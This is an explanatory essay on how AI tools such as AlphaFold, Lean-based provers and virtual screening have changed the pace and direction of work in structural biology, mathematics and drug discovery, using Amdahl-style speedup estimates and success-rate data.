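Research on fertilization shows what biologists still have to do after a prediction. According to *Same gene, opposite sexes*, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna showed in 2018 that fish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilized. The group did not know how Bouncer recognized sperm.

*A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81* (Deneke, Blaha and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group and its collaborators searched for an answer with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of the program that predicts how proteins fit together. They paired each of four sperm proteins already known to matter for fertility with about 1,400 other proteins from zebrafish testes, about 5,600 pairs in all. One of the best-scoring pairs included Tmem81, which no one had linked to fertilization. The program then predicted that Tmem81 forms a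 complex with two of the known proteins, Izumo1 and Spaca6, and that Bouncer fits into a cleft between those two.

The biologists then had to test this. They bred zebrafish and mice without the gene for Tmem81. The animals grew up normally, but the males were sterile, and putting the gene back into the testes restored their fertility. For one of the tests, each male mouse spent eight weeks with females while the researchers counted the pups. Further experiments showed that the fish sperm could not stick to the egg, while the mouse sperm stuck but could not fuse with it. Zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three proteins had also lost most or all of the other two, and when the researchers pulled one protein out of normal sperm, the others came with it. Both results would be expected if the three proteins form a complex.

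The group posted these results in July 2023. The final paper, which also included tests in human cells, appeared in *Cell* in October 2024, according to IMP's *Beginning of life* (2024), an account by Pauli's institute. Publication came almost 15 months after the first public version, and a structure predictor could not have shortened the journal's review.

The experiments were necessary because earlier test-tube work had suggested that the human versions of Izumo1 and Spaca6 do not bind to each other, and a high score from AlphaFold-Multimer could not have settled whether they do. Another team also picked out Tmem81 and predicted a complex of five proteins in *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, but published the prediction without laboratory tests. The assessment published with that paper lists the missing validation as a weakness and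 points to the zebrafish experiments of Deneke and colleagues as support for the prediction. A later preprint, *The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization*, adds two more proteins to the complex.

### A change of direction at much the same pace

The speedup on the Bouncer project is hard to estimate because the project might have stalled without a prediction. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Ryan Hill says the group would have had to wait and hope for someone else to make the breakthrough. Amdahl's formula compares two durations for the same project, so it doesn't account for how a tool affects which projects researchers choose.

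Suppose a laboratory can study either of two equally interesting proteins, and each needs three years of experiments to find out what it does. One has a known structure, while the other would first need two years of crystallography. Before AlphaFold2, the projects took three and five years, so the laboratory would usually pick the protein with the known structure. A predicted structure replaces the crystallography, so both projects now take three years. Work on the second protein is 1.67 times faster, which is the most Amdahl's law allows when the accelerated step took 40% of the original time. But a laboratory that used to pick proteins with known structures still finishes one project every three years, although it can now choose from more proteins.

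This fits the pattern in the data, where researchers turned to unsolved proteins without a clear rise in total output. It also means that counts of papers and structures may understate what biologists gained. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 scored worse on a standard measure of quality, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for the poorer X-ray data behind those structures. Users were apparently attempting harder proteins. Solving harder proteins at the same rate as before is some progress, and the neglected proteins may matter more than the familiar ones.

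Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim in its five-year retrospective, *AlphaFold*, where Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write that the program has "accelerated the pace of science". That is very likely true of many projects that needed a protein structure and had none. For biology as a whole, there is much better evidence that research changed direction than that it sped up.

### Early drug research

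Because many people hoped that AlphaFold2 would lead to new drugs, Hill and Stein repeated their comparison with published tests of whether small molecules bind to or affect a given protein, an early step in finding a drug. They detected no shift towards the previously unsolved proteins. Their estimate is a relative increase of 2 percent, but the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 22 percent to a rise of 34 percent. The results therefore do not rule out a shift as large as the average one in basic research. Only about 1 percent of the proteins had any recorded test, and drug companies never publish many of their tests.

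If early drug research really did not shift, one possible reason is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins most useful for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, because as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them. Their argument does not rule the explanation out, since a protein that no approved drug acts on may still have a known structure.

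They find it more likely that researchers need more than a structure to start. Before testing thousands of molecules against a protein, researchers want evidence that it plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals much like those on Tmem81. If so, free structures moved the bottleneck to a later step, finding out what the proteins do. Hill and Stein found that papers linking previously unsolved proteins to disease had increased markedly by 2024, so some of the missing evidence may be emerging.

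Other measures of practical use are mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no such increase across the overall work of researchers who used it. AlphaFold2 users and their papers were 23 to 34 percent more likely to be cited in patents, about the same advantage as for other recent advances in the field.

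Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, offers two reasons why there was no large boost to applied research. Five years may be too short to see one, and AlphaFold2 covers only a narrow slice of the work that leads to a new product. If time is the main problem, the benefits will arrive without further change, but if the tool is too narrow, waiting will help much less unless other steps also become faster. Hill takes the second view further, telling Kellogg Insight that automating any single task would have no meaningful effect on the rate of drug discovery. The data are too noisy to support so strong a claim, and the claim leaves out the chance that better-understood targets fail less often in trials.

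It is too early to judge AlphaFold's effect by approved drugs. Hill and Stein give 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug, so a project that began with one of the first predictions in July 2021 would normally reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

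## Proof search in mathematics

Biologists had to breed zebrafish and mice to test AlphaFold's prediction about fertilization. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a predicted protein function needs a test in a living system, whereas mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules. If slow experiments were all that held research back, mathematics should speed up enormously once AI can find proofs. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, so it is now possible to examine which steps stayed slow and whether narrow tools were enough to find the proofs.

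### How a computer finds and checks a proof

Many AI provers use Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as code. To pose a problem, someone writes the statement in Lean and puts the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. A proof is a sequence of tactics, small instructions that each change what remains to be shown. Suppose the statement is that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The induction tactic replaces it with two easier statements: the formula holds for the first number, and if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Other tactics prove both by algebra, and the proof is complete when nothing remains to be shown.

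A prover automates the choice of tactics. Its model takes the list of statements left to prove and proposes several tactics. Lean tries each one and returns either an error or a new list. The search program picks the most promising of these lists and runs the model on it to get more tactics. If ten tactics look plausible at every point, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 tactics, so the search is practical only if the model's proposals are usually good.

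A wrong guess by the model wastes computing time but does not lead to a false proof, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks every part of the finished proof. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust the kernel and make sure that the Lean statement means what they intended.

The best-known narrow prover is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024. For its training, a version of the general model Gemini first translated about a million problems into Lean (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), producing roughly 80 million formal statements (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). AlphaProof then learned by trial and error, receiving a reward when Lean verified a proof. For a hard problem, it also trained on variants of that problem before returning to the original. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for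 geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

### The steps before and after the proof

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides mathematical research into six stages: discovering a pattern and proposing a conjecture, solving the problem, verifying the solution, understanding why it works, communicating it, and applying it elsewhere. A prover combined with Lean handles the solving and verifying. Before the prover can start, someone has to choose the problem, find good definitions, state a conjecture and translate it into formal language.

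Mathematical statements are easy to mistranslate into Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on a public collection of formal conjectures and got a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved two decades ago. The Lean version had left out one of the conjecture's conditions, so the prover had correctly disproved a different statement.

An informal question can also be ambiguous. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green then clarified that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't prove that version, so the team used numerical calculations to find a likely counterexample and translated it into Lean. The agent then proved that the counterexample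 worked.

AI can do part of the translation. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 open questions about number sequences into formal statements. To catch errors, they required the agent to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. After the agent found proofs, people still reviewed the statements and accepted 44 as correctly translated and new.

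Without a measurement of how mathematicians divide their time among these stages, we can only apply Amdahl's formula to hypothetical cases. If finding and checking proofs took half of the time needed to produce mathematics that other people understand and use, a tool that did both instantly would at most double the pace. But if the goal is only to learn whether a stated conjecture is true, the proof is nearly all of the work, so the possible speedup is very large. Most of the celebrated results of 2026 had this narrower goal.

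### Who did what in 2026

In February, a group of mathematicians set AI developers a test called First Proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the problems as ten lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem) from papers the group had written but not released. So the mathematicians had already chosen the questions, stated them precisely and found a use for the answers.

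Google DeepMind's entry in FirstProof was Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It runs on Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model. One part of the agent generates a proof, and another looks for flaws and sends the proof back for revision. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, gave it the ten problems unchanged and did not help with the proofs. They ran two versions of the agent and selected the better answer to each problem. A majority of the experts they consulted judged six of the ten problems solved. On one of the six, two of the seven experts thought the proof left out too much detail.

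Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Of their 12 answers, one contained a serious error, one was inadequate and one misread the question. Because the proofs were in prose, experts had to read them to find these faults. Feng and colleagues consider reliability the main bottleneck for AI in research mathematics and suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for more accurate ones.

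The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's general model, Claude. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge released a four-page note and a large body of Lean code but no conventional paper. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A specialist therefore chose the problem and steered the early work.

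The proof ran to about 17 million lines, and checking it took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), written by the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own checks also confirmed a broader version of the hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

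In December, Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. The new proof concerns imaginary quadratic fields, number systems built by adding the square root of a negative number. It shows that their class groups have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, as predicted. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching result for third powers in 1971. For fifth powers, mathematicians had not even shown that the average stays below some fixed limit, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

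Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the first discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only human collaborator, guided Cogentic and also used Aletheia 2, a successor to the First Proof agent. Cogentic also wrote the Lean versions of the main theorems, which passed the check. It is hard to judge from outside how much depended on Pagano's guidance, but Cogentic did most of what mathematicians would normally count as finding the proof.

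### Whether narrow provers were enough

All three of these results came from general models, but nobody reported running a narrow prover on the same problems, so the results do not show that one would have failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two more directly. They built an agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof in Lean and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. They then gave those nine problems to simpler systems. AlphaProof alone solved none, while a basic loop in which Gemini revised its proof after each error message from Lean solved all nine. The same loop with smaller Gemini models solved none.

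The comparison slightly favours the general model, because it used nine problems that an agent built around Gemini had already solved. AlphaProof probably would not have solved a different nine, though, since the full agent could call it during its attempts on all 353.

In one of the nine problems, the general model, Gemini, divided the proof into the short, well-defined pieces that the narrow prover, AlphaProof, was good at proving. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other written with only those digits in base 4. Erdős and his collaborators wanted to know whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in a precise technical sense. Gemini predicted that they do not, sketched a proof and passed its parts to AlphaProof, which proved all but one of them in ten minutes. Gemini classed the remaining part as too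 large and broke it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof proved after several more revisions.

Moalla and colleagues compared systems on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. AlphaProof had proved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, also proved 50 in a simple Lean loop with a budget of less than 30 cents per problem, and 64 with about five dollars per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger general model, proved 78. The general models may have been helped by seeing some of the solutions in training. But GPT-5.6 Sol also settled 8 of 236 problems listed as open, whose solutions are much less likely to have been in its training data.

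AlphaProof's age explains only part of the gap. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a newer model built for Lean, solved 34. A company might still close the gap by spending far more on a specialized prover. On current evidence, though, narrow provers are useful assistants on research problems but are not enough by themselves.

However, a general model can still be used for the narrow task of proving. In the loops that Tsoukalas and Moalla tested, the model received a formal statement and returned a proof, but it did not choose the problem or decide what to do with the result. These results therefore show that one step needed a broadly capable model, not that an agent has to run the whole project.

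Such a model may need less added structure when its feedback is better. Moalla and colleagues found that a simple loop often matched elaborate systems of several cooperating agents, as long as Lean returned errors quickly. Liu, who develops agents that write proofs in prose, gives examples in which a model failed alone but succeeded when a separate agent refereed its work. He selected these examples from his own systems, but the difference makes sense because Lean reports exactly where a formal proof fails, while finding the errors in a prose proof takes a critical reader.

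### More proofs than people can read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that mathematicians would probably need months, if not years, to take stock of them. One specialist spending a week on each would need almost 14 years to read them all. OpenAI soon withdrew three because of a misplaced minus sign, and Liu reports that it revised another fourteen.

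Formal checking only partly reduced the burden. OpenAI listed about 42 percent of the manuscripts as formally verified in Lean, but a few of the Lean statements had technical errors. Johan Commelin, who directs the organization that supports Lean's library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts must read a Lean statement to confirm that it matches the claim in the paper. He had the impression that some of these statements were weaker than the claims. Other manuscripts appeared correct but were very hard to read. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested treating the collection as something like raw data.

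In Amdahl's terms, the bottleneck had moved from finding proofs to reading them. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, predicts "serious 'proof indigestion'" in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). He wants automatic checking to become standard and cover proofs in ordinary language as well as in Lean. Mathematicians would then know which proofs are correct, but they would still have to work out which ideas in them matter.

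In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to the race itself. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy worked well until recently because the person who solved a hard problem nearly always understood the solution and could explain it to others, but with AI, people can solve a problem without understanding the solution.

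Theoretical computer scientists have changed their rules for the same reason. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number. The rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI, but they require evidence that at least one person understands the result.

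AI also speeds up explanation, but so far by less. Five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. But the guide derived the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright. The proof passed its formal checks within a day but still had no complete human explanation on 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

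Shorter results can pass through these steps sooner. In January an AI system solved an Erdős problem and gave its proof only in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable version of the proof that a mathematician wrote with much help from ChatGPT and then checked by hand. In May a general model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument, and according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they also simplified it and put it in context. There are too few experts to do this for hundreds of results at a time.

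### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Mathematicians can use a certified theorem without understanding its proof, because they need to know only that it is true and exactly what it states. Number theorists have spent decades proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results stopped being conditional as soon as the proof passed its checks. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. That guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Later provers can also load the theorem into Lean and build on it, even if no person has read its proof.

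This reply is strong when the next step needs only the fact that the theorem is true, but weaker when it needs the idea behind the proof, for instance to adapt the method to a problem the theorem does not cover. Suppose a theorem would take three years to prove, and other mathematicians would need one more year to understand the proof well enough to reuse its method. An instant prover eliminates the wait for the theorem but cuts the wait for the method only from four years to one. Even that fourfold speedup assumes that understanding the proof still takes a year. It could take longer, because a mathematician who spends three years finding a proof learns much about it along the way, while readers of a machine's proof start from scratch.

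Future AI systems may reuse methods that no person understands. Human understanding would then no longer limit how fast new theorems appear, but people, who still choose which theorems are worth having, would need it to make that choice. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an enthusiastic account of November's results, also concludes that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the output.

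## Screening for drugs and materials

Drug developers can learn whether a molecule helps patients only by giving it to patients, which takes years. By comparison, mathematicians needed about a day to check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Chemists had fast tools for choosing molecules long before the current AI models, so drug developers have decades of experience with fast selection followed by slow testing.

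### Scoring molecules before making them

Virtual screening is a way to choose which molecules to test. It starts with a library, a list of often millions of molecules that chemists own or could make. A model scores each molecule for how likely it is to have a wanted property, usually binding to a particular protein. Some models fit the molecule into the protein's shape and estimate how tightly it would bind. Others learn from past laboratory results which chemical features tend to go with binding. Chemists then make or buy the highest-scoring molecules and test them. The hit rate is the share of tested molecules that have the property.

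Suppose 1,000 molecules in a library of a million bind to the protein. A chemist who tested 500 at random would probably find none of them. If the model's 500 top-ranked molecules include 50 binders, the hit rate is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Finding 50 binders by random testing would take about 50,000 tests. The model has missed the other 950, but that hardly matters if the chemists need only a few good starting points.

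*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes such a filter by the share of good candidates it keeps (the true positive rate) and the share of bad ones it keeps (the false positive rate). The filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. In the example, the model keeps 5 percent of the binders and 0.045 percent of the other molecules, so the ratio improves about 111 times, from 1:999 to 1:9. Drug development is a series of such filters, and their effects multiply.

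The search for a binding molecule considers only some of the properties that a drug needs, according to the supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender. The molecule must also dissolve, reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do little harm elsewhere. The makers of imatinib and rentosertib both had to redesign molecules that already bound well.

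### How much sooner a drug could arrive

A drug project usually begins with a target, a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and choose a candidate, which they test for safety in animals. Phase I trials then test mainly safety and dose, typically in about 50 people. Phase II trials give the drug to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it in larger groups. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

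Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the length and cost of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives success rates for 2014 to 2023, based on 10,954 development programmes. The table combines the two, with costs in millions of 2018 dollars for each drug that enters the stage.

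| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost | Success rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success rate, Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% | not given |
| Phase I | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% | 91.8% |

A drug that passes every stage takes 117 months, or 9.8 years. If AI made all the work before human trials instantaneous, the drug would arrive 2.6 years sooner, an overall speedup of 1.36. The same calculation gives 1.3 for cancer drugs and just under 1.5 for eye drugs, whose trials and reviews are shorter. These figures assume that AI also makes animal studies instantaneous, though no screening model performs them.

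More recent figures lead to a similar limit. Median clinical development time reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives 2.5 to four years as the usual time from starting a project to choosing a candidate. Removing four years of discovery from a 14-year project would make it 1.4 times as fast. The true speedup is somewhat lower because the 14 years exclude the animal studies between choosing a candidate and the first trial.

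Insilico Medicine took 12 to 18 months per candidate across 22 projects, BioSpace reports. On a 14-year project, that saves one to three years and makes the whole path to approval 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. The Next Web (2026) puts the saving from AI at 30 to 40 percent of early discovery time, which would make the same path about 1.1 times as fast. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025, which would cancel part of the gain.

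The limit is higher for a company that wants more approvals from the same budget. Work before human trials makes up only 7 percent of the direct cost of a successful drug. But about 12 projects start for every drug that reaches approval, and the share rises to 27 percent once Sertkaya and colleagues include the failures. It reaches 40 percent when they also count the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, because companies pay for early work many years before any sales. If this early work were free, the same budget would pay for 1.4 to 1.7 times as many approvals. These shares are uncertain because Sertkaya and colleagues took the ratio of early to clinical costs from an older study. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports another estimate, by Paul and colleagues, which puts discovery and preclinical work at 33 percent of direct costs.

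### Better choices against faster ones

According to Chancellor's figures, only 6.7 percent of drugs that enter Phase I trials reach the market, down from 10.4 percent in an analysis published in 2014. A tool that chose better candidates would therefore help even if it saved no time. If better selection raised the success rate from one drug in ten to two in ten, a company would get twice as many approvals from the same number of candidates.

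Patients would also get a treatment sooner. Suppose one new drug for a disease enters trials each year, and trials and review take ten years. If one in ten drugs succeeds, the first that works is on average the tenth, so patients wait ten years for it to enter trials and ten more for approval. If two in ten succeed, the first that works is on average the fifth, and the total wait falls from 20 years to 15. Instant discovery would bring the same drugs forward by four years at most.

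The size of the gain depends on which trials the better candidates pass. The next table applies Chancellor's success rates to the costs from Sertkaya and colleagues, but keeps their figure of 68 percent for the work before trials. It leaves out the cost of capital and studies after approval.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Approvals from the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $694 million | 1 |
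| All work before human trials becomes free | $434 million | 1.6 times |
| Phase I success rate doubles | $511 million | 1.4 times |
| Phase II success rate doubles | $437 million | 1.6 times |

Doubling the Phase II success rate is worth as much as eliminating the cost of all work before the first human trial. Doubling the Phase I rate is worth less, because the company then pays for twice as many Phase II trials, most of which still fail. If the Phase II success rate doubled and the early work also became free, the same budget would produce 2.3 times as many approvals.

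The review led by Bender reached a similar conclusion with its own model. Co-author David Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that the review compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect. Much AI work still focuses on finding molecules that bind, where data are plentiful and modelling is easier.

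### Why a better test can beat a bigger library

Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A model that predicts binding provides little evidence about that. Scannell and Bosley studied a broader version of this problem. They asked how much drug developers gain from testing more candidates and how much they gain from using tests that better predict outcomes in patients.

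From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law of computing progress, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, the tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and testing a library of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper. These improvements did not stop the decline, so something else must have been getting worse or holding the process back.

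Scannell and Bosley focus on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the test is useless. In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true quality, both of which follow bell curves. Developers keep only the highest-scoring candidates, and a larger library of candidates lets them be more selective.

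In this model, the average true quality of the chosen candidates is their average score multiplied by the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and the developers keep the best-scoring candidate in 10,000. These candidates have an average score of 3.96 and an average true quality of 0.4 × 3.96 = 1.58. Screening ten times as many raises the average score to 4.48 and the quality to 1.79. Screening a hundred times as many raises the quality to 1.98. Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 with the original library also gives 0.5 × 3.96 = 1.98.

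A change of 0.1 in the correlation can therefore help as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of candidates. Scannell and Bosley also calculated the chance that a chosen candidate is a true success, and found a similar pattern. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased that chance more than screening ten times as many candidates did. They suggest that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. When the correlation is very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more candidates achieves almost nothing.

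Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. Scannell and Bosley compared chains of tests in which each test passed the top tenth of its candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 had to screen 70 for each one, and more of the final choices were wrong. A second test can even make the choices worse if it mostly agrees with the first and is only weakly related to the outcome in patients. Two AI models trained on the same laboratory data could easily have this problem, since they would tend to rank the same wrong molecules highly.

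Their explanation for Eroom's law is that an animal or laboratory model that predicts human benefit well soon leads to good treatments, and researchers then turn to diseases for which the models are poor. This hypothesis is hard to check, because measuring how well a model predicts human benefit would mean giving many drugs to patients regardless of what the model predicted. Other causes surely contributed. Chancellor points out that existing treatments raise the standard a new drug has to meet. The mathematical result is better supported than this historical explanation, though it also depends on the assumed bell curves and on good candidates being rare.

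An AI model is limited by its training data. Suppose a model learns to predict how well molecules kill tumour cells in a dish, and the dish results have a correlation of 0.4 with benefit to patients. Even a model that predicted the dish results perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.4 with that benefit. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the dish results, and its errors are unrelated to patient benefit, its correlation with that benefit falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model can rank a billion molecules in the time a laboratory needs to test a thousand, which partly makes up for the lower correlation, but the example above shows that the benefit grows slowly as candidates are added. Shaywitz adds that results can change with the cell type, the concentration and even the laboratory, so pooling many data sets does not necessarily improve predictions of patient benefit.

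AI could do more good by raising predictive validity itself, for example by using patients' genes to identify which proteins cause a disease. A protein's shape reveals little about whether it causes a disease, which may help explain why Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed. Scannell and Bosley noted a rise in approvals from about 2012 and attributed it to cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, for which researchers can match a laboratory test closely to the disease and so better predict whether a drug will work. Imatinib is an early example of a drug for such a disease.

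### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

So far, drugs developed with AI have done clearly better than other drugs only in Phase I trials. If AI had improved the choice of targets and molecules in the way that matters most, these drugs should also succeed more often in Phase II.

The number of such drugs depends on how much AI involvement is required for a drug to count. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026 but warns against treating it as authoritative. Trackers list about 94 in Phase I and 56 in Phase II. According to IntuitionLabs, a stricter analysis from 2024 counted 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development.

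That analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80 to 90 percent of the molecules succeeded in Phase I. The best comparison so far is in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), which describes a smaller set of programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. All came from small, young companies, and the institute compared them with programmes at similar companies that did not use AI. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes passed Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare.

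Equal success in Phase II suggests that AI has done more than help weak drugs through their safety trials. If it hadn't, more of them should have failed at the next stage, as Roland points out. But it also means that AI has not yet made drugs more likely to work in patients. Raising the Phase I rate from 47 to 75 percent, with the later rates unchanged, would produce about 1.6 times as many approvals per drug entering trials and 1.24 times as many from the same budget. These estimates are optimistic because 47 percent is the industry average, which includes large companies, and they may stop doubtful drugs sooner. Chancellor found that Phase I success had fallen from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit at that stage and drop drugs that show none. A high Phase I pass rate can therefore reflect good molecules or lenient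 decisions about which drugs to continue. Comparing companies of similar size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Other figures for Phase II look slightly better but depend on very few trials. The data firm PitchBook estimates that AI drugs succeed 40 percent of the time in Phase II, against an industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace. AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials when the estimate was made. If all ten were in Phase II, a 40 percent success rate means that four succeeded. Ten drugs with the industry-average success rate would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

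Results for individual drugs are just as mixed. In the 12-week Phase IIa trial of rentosertib, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. That is encouraging for a disease that normally gets steadily worse, but the trial had only 71 patients, divided among several doses and placebo. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a mid-stage trial of a drug from the company Recursion, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, found it safe but produced little evidence that it worked.

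Primack and Rychlewski (2026) note in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that few of these drugs have gone beyond Phase II. One exception is GB-0895, an antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that its Phase III trial began in December 2025 and that rentosertib's was due to start at the end of August 2026. Each patient takes rentosertib for a year and enrolment will probably take many months, so results from the rentosertib trial are unlikely before 2028.

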